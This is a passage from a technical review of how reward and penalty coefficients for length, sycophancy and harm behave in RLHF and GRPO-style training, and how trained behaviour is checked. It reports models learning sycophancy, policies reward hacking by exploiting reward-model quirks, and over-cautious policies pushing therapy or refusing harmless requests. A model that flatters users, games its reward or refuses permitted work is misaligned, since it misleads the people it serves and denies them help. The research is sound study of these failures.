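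There is little data for setting a personal coefficient for every user. PRISM participants held a median of six conversations, from which Chen and colleagues could estimate individual weights only poorly. Personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's pooled choices improved it by 1.11. In a simulation, *The Value of Personalization* found that 40 comparisons per user recovered 58% of the benefit of knowing that user's tastes. Real users' tastes would probably be harder to learn, because the simulated users followed the fitted model exactly.

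Personalisation can also strengthen the faults that the penalties target. In *PRISM-X* (Chen et al., 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years, and fine-tuning on one person's preferences gained little over using pooled ones. The fine-tuning was associated with a rise in the sycophancy score from 2.17 to 2.70 in the baseline type of conversation. Answers also became about a third longer. A system that learned each user's taste for flattery and reduced λ_syc to match would give the most flattery to the users who are most responsive to it.

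For length and formatting, developers can keep one coefficient in training and let users adjust the result with instructions, which requires no retraining. In *The Value of Personalization*, the researchers described a simulated user's tastes in the prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fitted preference model predicted that the user would choose the new answer over Gemini's ordinary one 68% of the time. Much of that gain came from adding or leaving out web links, and no real users voted on the new answers.

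### Sycophancy

The best-known estimate of the taste for agreement comes from Anthropic's 2023 study, led by Mrinank Sharma. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature φ is +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression,

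P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

with a prior that pulls every effect α towards zero. On held-out pairs, it predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data managed about 72%, so the 23 features capture most of what that model had learned to predict.

A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56% (α = 0.24). The prior may make these effects look slightly too small. Raters rewarded truthfulness, but matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was also among the strongest features. Matching remained among the strongest when the researchers left out a sixth of the data at a time and when they removed other features from the regression, although authoritativeness was sometimes stronger.

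This regression's estimate, α, has the wrong sign to serve as λ_syc. Raters reward agreement, so α is positive, and using it as a weight in the reward would train the policy to agree. Subtracting it would only make the reward neutral toward agreement, as in the 60% example.

This α also doesn't isolate sycophancy, because an answer that gives a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe matches the user's preferences too. And because truthfulness is a separate feature, α describes the value of agreement between two equally truthful answers. When an answer endorses a user's false belief, the regression adds the gain from agreeing to the loss from being untrue. It has no term for any extra damage a falsehood may do by confirming what the user already thinks.

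Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguish between agreeing with users who are right and agreeing with users who are wrong. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Each figure is larger than its dataset's overall average, so part of the measured preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers. Subtracting the average effect on every prompt would therefore lower the reward for agreeing with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising agreement only where the user's view is false.

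The advantage of agreement that a sycophancy penalty has to cancel also varies with the stakes of the claim, but not in a consistent direction. In Chatbot Arena, it was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it was 12.5 for low-stakes claims and 2.9 for high-stakes ones. This is another reason to measure the reward gap for agreement in the finished reward model.

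Users' votes are a poor guide to the rest of the penalty because flattery can keep people from noticing the harm it does them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. Participants also trusted these models more and considered them less biased, so such users will probably vote sincerely for the flattering answer. A reward built from users' clicks, like the one OpenAI added before the GPT-4o rollback, can train the policy to flatter them.

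### Harm

A user who asks for a harmful answer often wants it. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A more complete answer is more helpful but also more harmful. The potential victims aren't part of the conversation, so they don't get to rate the answer.

Arena votes show the same taste on a larger scale. *EvalTree* (2025) examines comparisons in which an automatic filter flagged only one answer as toxic. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 50.9% of these comparisons, the other answer in 28.0%, and neither in the rest. Excluding ties, the toxic answer won 64% of comparisons, which corresponds to a coefficient of +0.60. The non-toxic answer was often a refusal, so voters may have disliked being refused more than they liked toxicity. Either way, a harm coefficient fitted to these votes would reward the harmful answer.

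Researchers can reverse the sign of a coefficient by asking raters a different question. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two sets of comparisons collected at Anthropic. In one, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers treated the more harmful answer as the rejected one in training. The workers only ranked the answers by harm, and the researchers decided to penalise it.

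Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one set did significantly worse than chance on the other, so what it had learned led it to score the wrong response higher in more than half the pairs. A model that has learned to reward full compliance will tend to favour the robbery plan, and one that has learned to reward refusals will tend to favour unhelpful answers to ordinary questions.

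Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely resolved this conflict, especially in large models. Bai and colleagues also multiplied the harmlessness part of the training loss by a weight between 1 and 10. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter model. They suggest that large models learn to recognise which kind of request they are scoring. For large models, accuracy on preference data therefore gives a developer little basis for choosing between weights of 1 and 10.

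The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness still mattered when Bai and colleagues trained policies. Many early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that training had emphasised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little, and partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They chose that share by looking at the policies' behaviour. The preference data also contained few examples of a good reply later in a harmful conversation, such as one that explains the problem and tries to dissuade the user, because workers always continued with the more harmful answer.

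Votes also provide little information about severity. A Bradley-Terry coefficient measures how consistently people choose one answer over another. If 99% of people reject an answer with an ugly layout and 99% reject one that recommends a lethal dose, both faults get a coefficient of −4.6. The developer has to add information about how much harm each fault can do.

Serious cases are also too rare in ordinary votes for a reliable estimate, and user feedback can even favor harmful responses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that some positive feedback came from people who were trying to get around a model's safeguards and encouraging it to continue with a harmful task.

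### Changing the question, the rater or the timing

Changing how developers collect preference data helps with these failures only if raters can tell which answer is better on the quality they are judging. Developers can have raters judge harm separately from helpfulness, as they did for Safe RLHF, and can give them clearer instructions about honesty. But Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful", and the workers still often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and language models rate several qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict. The language models became markedly better at judging factual accuracy, but the crowdworkers did not improve significantly.

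Developers can also use raters who didn't write the prompt and have no stake in being right. Anthropic tested this in a 2023 study using 266 common misconceptions. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of answers, one that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The test was hard because the researchers had picked the most persuasive agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts and the workers couldn't look anything up. Independent raters aren't swayed by hearing their own view confirmed, but they still need time, sources or expertise to recognise a convincing falsehood.

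Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using representative groups of raters, such as the annotators from five countries behind Community Alignment, and rebalancing the data so that the reward for agreement isn't concentrated on claims that need correcting. But for length, an independent rater may be a worse judge than the user, because a paid annotator doesn't need the information and may not mind reading three extra paragraphs.

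Ratings collected later could reveal harms that users can't see at first. Someone who receives praise for a weak business plan may rate the answer highly that day and poorly a year later, and votes cast during the conversation can't capture this change. But delayed ratings would be slow to collect, and users would often struggle to separate the effect of the advice from that of other events. Such ratings would be most useful for checking a sycophancy penalty that the developer had already chosen.

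Developers could ask people to vote on the trade-off directly. A representative panel might choose between a model that refuses 3% more harmless requests and one that gives one more dangerous answer in every 10,000. Developers could use those votes to set a penalty, so the limitation applies to users' choices between answers rather than to every kind of preference. Someone would still have to decide who sits on the panel and whether a majority may accept a risk that falls mainly on other people.

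The table sets out how these sources of information could combine for each coefficient.

| Coefficient | What preferences supply | What the developer decides | What tuning on validation prompts settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ_length | Users' average taste for length, and how it varies by task and person | Whether to keep, cancel or override that taste, and how much weight to give the cost of long answers | The value that removes the reward model's excess and gives suitable lengths on each type of prompt |
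| λ_syc | The size of the reward for agreement that the penalty must first cancel | Which beliefs count as false, and how much agreement with them is acceptable | The value that reaches this target while the model still agrees with users who are right |
| λ_harm | How much users value compliance, and how raters rank answers when asked about harm | What counts as harm, how to weigh severity and third parties, and what rate is acceptable | The value that meets the limit without too many refusals of harmless requests |

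## Whether a coefficient has the effect its size suggests

In the exact solution to the training problem, a coefficient has the effect its size suggests, so doubling λ_harm doubles the deduction from a harmful answer's log-odds. Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rescales rewards before using them. This can cancel a coefficient's effect on one prompt but leave it unchanged on another.

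### How GRPO rescales the reward

For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of answers from the policy, often between 4 and 16, and adds up each answer's rewards and penalties to get a total R. It then turns the totals into advantages:

A = (R − average R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and larger advantages have a stronger effect. Because answers are compared with each other, the developer doesn't need to train a second model to predict how well the policy usually does on a prompt.

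Suppose a group contains four correct answers to a maths problem, each worth 1 point, and the penalty is λ per 100 tokens.

| Tokens | R with λ = 0.01 | R with λ = 1 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | +1.16 |
| 200 | 0.98 | −1 | +0.39 |
| 300 | 0.97 | −2 | −0.39 |
| 400 | 0.96 | −3 | −1.16 |

λ multiplies both the differences between the answers and their standard deviation, so it cancels. A developer who chose 0.01 so that length would only break ties gets full pressure on length whenever there is a tie.

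The coefficient matters again if correctness varies. Suppose there are two right answers and two wrong ones, with one of each pair 200 tokens long and the other 400. With λ = 0.01, the short right answer gets +0.88 and the long one +0.85, so length hardly counts. With λ = 1, the long right answer gets −0.39 and the short wrong one gets +0.39.

The pressure on length depends on how often the answers in a group are all correct or all incorrect. With groups of four, this happens 12.5% of the time if the policy solves the problem half the time, and 81% of the time if it solves it 95% of the time. A small, fixed length coefficient λ will therefore put more pressure on length as the policy improves.

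GRPO also loses information when an answer does well on several rewards at once. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward, the totals are (0, 1) when the second answer earns one and (0, 2) when it earns both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases, so earning the second reward does not increase the answer's advantage.

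### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, propose normalising before adding. For each reward k, their method (also called GDPO) computes

A_k = (r_k − average r_k in the group) / (standard deviation of r_k in the group),

and then combines the results with the developer's weights:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

The last step rescales A across the whole batch of prompts so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Before that step, the second answer in the example gets +0.71 if it earns one reward and +1.41 if it earns both.

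Each weight now multiplies a quantity with a standard deviation of one. This is like matching the spread of penalty and reward before a sweep, except that GDPO does it separately for each prompt. GDPO also restores the coefficient's effect in the group of four correct answers, where the correctness term is zero and the length term is w times the advantages in the table. As long as correctness varies on other prompts in the batch, a weight of 0.01 gives this group far smaller advantages than a weight of 1.

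Some combinations of rewards still cancel when each reward is normalised separately. If three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero. *GDPO* gives this example and suggests that separate normalisation preserves a signal that GRPO loses, but with equal weights both methods lose it. Unequal weights would preserve the signal in both.

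Liu and colleagues compared the methods on competition maths, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results below are for AIME, the hardest of their five benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over the limit, GRPO | Over the limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
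| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Across the five benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons and higher accuracy in ten. Accuracy on AIME still fell below its starting level for every model. Before training, between 71% and 92% of AIME answers ran past 4,000 tokens, so a limit of that length was bound to lower accuracy.

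The researchers tested GDPO on a tool-calling task, where the model has to call the right function in the right format, and averaged the results over five training runs. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller. The researchers also tried the simplest fix, keeping GRPO's sum but skipping the division by the standard deviation. With this change, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format.

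### Easy rewards and hard ones

Normalising alone didn't make the weights reliable. Liu and colleagues fixed the correctness weight at 1 for the 7-billion-parameter model and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit moved by at most 1.3 points with either method, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently raise it. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

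This is likely because keeping an answer short is much easier than solving the problem. In a run with equal weights, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Half the weight was evidently still enough for the policy to earn nearly all of the length reward.

Changing the reward helped. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, so the policy could no longer earn it by stopping before it had solved the problem. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight now steadily increased the number of long answers, as expected. With GRPO, the new reward gave 53.3% accuracy and 29.2% overlong answers.

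### Weights that change during training

Several groups have responded by adjusting the weights according to statistics of the rewards. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, is adjusted in response to a breach of a stated limit.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, observe that a policy learns different rewards at different times. In one tool-calling run, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, around when the format reward began to rise rapidly. They argue that once a reward has levelled off, the remaining differences between answers are mostly noise.

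Their example has four answers. The first reward is close to 1 for all of them, but by chance answer 1 is 0.03 below average and answer 2 is 0.03 above. The policy has barely begun to learn the second reward, on which answer 1 scores 0.04 and the others 0. This puts answer 1 0.03 above average on the second reward, which only cancels its shortfall on the first, so GRPO ranks answer 2 first. GDPO can amplify such noise, because it rescales each reward to a standard deviation of one within the group, however small the original differences. Answers of 300, 301, 302 and 303 tokens therefore get the same length advantages as answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400.

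SAW weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, over the current batch:

weight of reward k = CV_k / (sum of all the CVs).

If the four answers were the whole batch, the first reward would get about 1% of the weight and answer 1 would come out on top. The calculation adds less than 3% to training time. These are the results against equal fixed weights:

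| Task | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B model | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3B model | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, 1.5B model (out of 20) | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

The gains are consistent but small. The averages are over repeated evaluations, so they don't capture variation between training runs. The same Gemini model also supplied the training reward and graded the summaries. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, later tested SAW on writing database queries, with several training seeds. Adding SAW to GDPO lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 67.32% to 65.92% and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's from 71.55% to 72.24%.

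Zhai and colleagues' own method changes which parts of the answer each reward affects and leaves the weights unchanged. GRPO and GDPO give every token in an answer the same advantage, so a missing format tag also penalizes a correct query. The new method computes the policy's probability for each token in its answer with and without the information behind each reward, such as a database error message, and applies the reward mainly to the tokens whose probabilities change. With equal weights, it reached 68.60% and 73.15%. A coefficient's effect can therefore depend on which tokens the penalty applies to as well as on the coefficient's size.

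Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use how nearly the policy has satisfied each reward. Their method, SA-MRPO, starts from GDPO and replaces each weight w_k with

w_k · (1 − s_k)^γ,

where s_k is the average reward in the batch as a fraction of its possible range. At γ = 0 this is GDPO. A larger γ moves weight away from rewards that are close to their maximum.

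In single training runs on maths problems, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but exceeded the length budget more often in 10 of the 15. A second experiment used two or three seeds per method and included other adaptive methods. DVAO sets weights by the variance of each reward, GD²PO reduces conflicts between rewards, and Focal tracks how fully the policy has satisfied each rubric criterion.

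| Method | Weights | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | Fixed | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | Fixed | 42.6% | 487 |
| GD²PO | Adaptive | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | Adaptive | 40.0% | 508 |
| Focal, adapted | Adaptive | 45.3% | 574 |
| SAW | Adaptive | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | Adaptive | 49.9% | 856 |

Two of the five adaptive methods did worse than GDPO's fixed weights. The two best also wrote much longer answers than GDPO, so a developer might have gained some of that accuracy by choosing a lower fixed weight for length. The comparison between SA-MRPO and SAW is better controlled because their answers were equally long, but the gap of 2.5 points is not much larger than the variation between seeds.

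Adaptive weights also make the stated coefficients harder to interpret. Suppose two rewards have equal coefficients, and the policy has the first 90% satisfied and the second 40% satisfied. An answer has normalised scores of +1.5 on the first and −0.5 on the second. GDPO would reinforce this answer because the scores sum to +1.0. SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 would discourage it because the adaptive weights change the sum to 0.27 − 0.34 = −0.07.

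SA-MRPO lowers a reward's weight as its average nears the maximum, which could be dangerous for a harm penalty. If 1% of answers in a batch are harmful and helpfulness averages half its maximum, harmlessness is 99% satisfied, and with γ = 0.75 its weight falls to 0.03, compared with 0.59 for helpfulness. If one answer in a group of 16 is harmful, its normalised harmlessness score is −3.75. If that answer is also one standard deviation more helpful than average, GDPO would give it −2.75 and strongly discourage it, while SA-MRPO would give it about +0.48 and encourage it. Yet the remaining 1% may be what the developer most wants to remove. This is a prediction from the formula, since none of the experiments above included a harm reward.

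### A 3:1:1 weighting that failed to steer

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, July 2026) directly tested whether tripling a weight improves the quality it applies to. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it follows the notation's rules), readability (whether it is simple enough to understand) and fidelity (whether it matches a reference diagram). The training algorithm, GSPO, normalises total rewards within a group, as GRPO does. The researchers compared equal weights with weightings that gave one quality three times the weight of each of the others.

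| Weighting | Llama syntax | Llama readability | Llama fidelity | Qwen syntax | Qwen readability | Qwen fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Syntax tripled | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 |
| Readability tripled | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 |
| Fidelity tripled | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 |

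Giving any quality extra weight made Llama's diagrams worse on that quality. With Qwen, extra weight had the intended effect only for readability, where it also made the syntax worse. Extra weight on fidelity made Qwen's diagrams more readable and slightly less faithful.

Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. If a policy's answers are all about equally good on the emphasised quality, their ranking within a group depends on small, noisy differences. The three scores are also given to the same diagram, so a change that raises one can lower the others. Readability is the easiest to improve, since a simpler diagram nearly always scores higher on it, and that may be why Qwen drifted towards readability whatever the weights.

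Removing the penalty for invalid diagrams barely changed how many valid diagrams Qwen produced (104 out of 105, compared with 101), but its syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750 as the model came to produce nearly the same simple structure for every description. For Llama, the penalty made no significant difference.

It is uncertain how much of this comes from the weights. The researchers ran the equal weighting through two separately written programs that compute the same reward. Llama's syntax score was 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other. Without the initial supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839. The score can therefore fall to about 0.66 even with equal weights, and a single run can't show that tripling the syntax weight caused the fall in the table. The scores also leave out invalid diagrams, and Llama produced only 38 valid ones when the fidelity weight was tripled.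 The study is good evidence that a larger weight can't be assumed to work, but weaker evidence that equal weights are better.

### When helpfulness pays for harm

Even if training followed the weights perfectly, a good score in a weighted sum could offset a bad one. Suppose answer D scores 6 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and answer E scores 1 on both. With equal weights, D wins by 3 to 2. Doubling the weight on harmlessness puts E ahead by 3 to 0, but D would win again if its helpfulness score were above 9.

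Wang and colleagues (the 2024 group, not SA-MRPO's developers) add the logarithms of win probabilities instead of the raw scores. For each quality, they compute

u = log σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. If judgements of the different qualities are independent for a given answer, the sum of the u's is the log of the probability that the answer beats the reference on all of them.

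u rises almost one for one with the score when the score is well below the reference, then flattens out above it and never exceeds zero. With reference scores of zero, D gets −0.002 for helpfulness and −3.05 for harmlessness, while E gets −0.31 on each. E now leads by about 2.4, and extra helpfulness can add at most 0.002 to D's total. The flattening also limits the reward for tiny improvements. Raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its odds in training by 10 with raw scores, but only by about 1.01 after the transformation.

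Wang and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a small PaLM 2 model, comparing the transformation with the best of nine weighted sums. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards won more often at every distance from the starting policy, and the advantage was largest when the policy had moved far. There is little reward hacking at small distances, so the advantage there probably comes from no longer letting a high score on one quality make up for a low score on the other. Policies trained on the transformed rewards also relied less on advice to see a doctor or therapist, which had been an easy way to score well on harmlessness.

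The developer still has to choose a number, because the reference score replaces the weight. With a higher reference for helpfulness, training keeps optimizing helpfulness for longer. Wang and colleagues used the 75th percentile of the starting model's scores in policy training and the median in best-of-N, and they doubt that either is optimal. Using a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than no transformation, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary.

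Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from economics the idea that an extra unit of something is worth most to those who have least. Their preferred version is

u = ln(1 + r − τ) if r is above the threshold τ, and κ · (r − τ) otherwise,

with τ = 0 and κ = 2. They apply it to harmlessness only and add the helpfulness score unchanged. D then gets 6 − 6 = 0 and E gets 1 + 0.69 = 1.69, so E wins. But since helpfulness still counts in full, a helpfulness score of 8 would put D back in front. This version raises the price of harm without ruling out the purchase. Transforming both scores would come close to ruling it out, as D would then need a helpfulness score above 1,600.

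Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on rewards transformed to have a steeper slope below a threshold and a logarithm above it, and compared it with a policy trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, a language model judge preferred the new policy's answers for harmlessness in 75% of comparisons and for helpfulness in 52%. They didn't compare against the best weighted sum, as Wang and colleagues did, so a well-chosen λ_harm might have done as well. Their ablation also suggests this. With only the steeper slope, the win rates were 65% for harmlessness and 60% for helpfulness. With only the logarithm, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7% because the model dodged questions.

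The researchers still had to tune κ and the shape of the curve by grid search, and the results were sensitive to these choices. In one set of runs they transformed helpfulness instead. Raising κ from 2 to 3, which penalizes unhelpful answers more heavily, lowered the helpfulness win rate from 59% to 29% and raised the harmlessness win rate from 48% to 86%, the opposite of what a developer would have predicted from the size of the coefficient.

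### The case for fixed weights

One argument for fixed weights is that anyone can read them before training starts and recompute the reward of any answer afterwards. With SAW or SA-MRPO, the weights used in an update depend on the rest of the batch, so an auditor needs a log of every step. Adaptive methods also still need tuning. The best γ for SA-MRPO was 0.5 in one set of experiments, while 0.75 was the compromise chosen in another.

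Many of the failures above also have remedies that leave the weights fixed. Liu and colleagues' length weight behaved predictably once they normalised the rewards and made the easy reward conditional on the hard one. Developers can monitor the other failures by recording how much each term varies within groups and the share of groups in which only one term varies. If length begins to dominate because nearly every answer is correct, they can lower λ_length and record when and why. Developers can also combine fixed and adaptive weights, since SAW lets them multiply its weights by fixed priorities.

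The objection that helpfulness can offset harm is strongest when scores have no upper limit. If helpfulness lies between 0 and 1 and H is 1 for a harmful answer, any λ_harm above 1 gives every harmful answer a lower total reward than every harmless one. GRPO preserves that order within a group, but GDPO may not. For example, suppose half of a group of 16 answers are harmful and the harm weight is 1.5. All have a helpfulness of 0.5, except for one harmful answer with 0.6. Its total reward is −0.9, compared with 0.5 for the harmless answers. GDPO normalises helpfulness separately, which turns the 0.1 difference into an advantage of 3.75. Subtracting 1.45 for harm still leaves this answer with the largest advantage in the group. A developer who normalises rewards separately should therefore give credit for helpfulness only to harmless answers, as Liu and colleagues gave credit for brevity only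 to correct ones.

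## How the trained behaviour is checked

A coefficient's size is a poor guide to its effect, so developers have to test the behaviour it produces. They can score pairs of answers that differ in one trait, select answers with best-of-N, test the trained model on held-out prompts, and measure its answers to real users. The first two take little compute and can rule out bad coefficients before training. The last two catch failures that appear only after training has changed the policy or real people use it.

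### Answer pairs that differ in one trait

The developer writes versions of an answer that differ only in the penalised trait and compares their total rewards, penalties included. With a good λ_length, a padded answer scores lower than the original, but an answer with extra relevant detail does not. For sycophancy, the developer measures the reward gap between answers that agree and disagree with the user, once for false beliefs and once for true ones. For harm, the pairs should include one in which one answer helps with a harmless request that sounds dangerous and the other refuses it.

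Public benchmarks for reward models use similar comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives the reward model one good answer and three bad ones, and counts how often the good one scores highest. One part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There, the score gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right answers. A length penalty can lead to failure on this test by lowering the score of the wordier of two equally good answers. Published scores cover only the reward model, so a developer has to rerun the benchmark with the penalties included.

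A reward model's good benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the models' benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies that performed about the same. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different lineage than the policy, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models.

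Two narrower studies found weaker correlations. In *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, RewardBench 2 had a rank correlation of 0.63 with best-of-N results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own scores and PPO results, and 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. The published statistics suggest that the first study compared only about nine reward models and the second about six, so all these correlations are very uncertain.

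A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

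When RRM-32B chose correctly, its reasoning still missed the real difference between the answers in 37% to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's example of this fault, a reward model prefers a comforting answer because it has a bulleted list. A policy could exploit that by adding lists. But the comparison covers only two reward models, and Qwen3-14B may have benefited from belonging to the same family as the policy.

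### Scores compared across prompts

Pairs of answers to the same prompt don't test whether scores are comparable between prompts. That comparability matters for a fixed threshold like Llama 2's 0.15, for a limit on average cost, and for a filter that keeps the highest-scoring answers in a dataset. Best-of-N and GRPO don't depend on it.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, October 2026) tested filters of this kind. The method pools answers to many prompts, keeps the 30% that a reward model scores highest, and averages their human ratings. On 378 prompts with four answers each, six reward models selected answers with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. Random selection would have given 2.83.

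The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of other sampled answers to the same prompt. This doesn't change how answers to the same prompt rank, so a benchmark of answer pairs would give the same result. Yet the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The score differences between prompts, which Bradley-Terry training leaves unconstrained, evidently contained useful information about quality.

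Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained reward models with and without a loss term that matches each prompt's average score to its average human rating. Without the term, a 1.7-billion-parameter model ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected had an average rating 0.118 points lower, so choosing by pair accuracy would have meant picking the worse filter. They didn't test safety thresholds or cost limits. Since these also depend on comparing scores across prompts, developers should check them on labelled answers to many kinds of prompt.

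### Best-of-N at rising N

Best-of-N sampling shows the effect of selecting more strongly for the reward. The developer draws, say, 64 answers to each prompt, then uses the combined reward to select the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64. The reward of the selected answers rises with N almost by definition, so the developer also needs scores from people or from a reward model not used in the selection. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two scores as a measure of over-optimisation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this gap grows predictably with optimisation strength, so results at a few values of N can help predict over-optimisation at higher ones.

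The developer should also track each fault and its opposite. For example, if the model agrees less often with users' correct beliefs as N rises, λ_syc is too large or the agreement detector is penalising answers it shouldn't.

Best-of-N can only select answers that the starting policy already gives. Suppose the policy gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above everything else. A sample of 64 has a 0.6% chance of containing one, so the developer will probably never see the problem. But if training reached the exact solution with β = 1, the policy would give that kind of answer about 69% of the time.

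### Testing the trained model for overcorrection

Testing the policy on held-out prompts shows what it has learned, but only for the behaviours the developer measures. A penalty that is too strong causes the opposite fault, so developers also need to test for lost detail when they penalise length, needless contradiction when they penalise sycophancy, and over-refusal when they penalise harm.

For length, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a set of prompts for which a short answer is enough. Each prompt comes with a minimal sufficient answer, and the benchmark measures how much longer the model's answer is. This detects a length penalty that is too weak. However, YapBench deliberately measures length separately from correctness, so a model that left out something essential could still score well.

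*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) offers a way to detect lost detail. A judge scores an answer's coverage and comprehensiveness separately from its conciseness and readability. If coverage and comprehensiveness fall while the other two scores hold steady, the answers have lost information.

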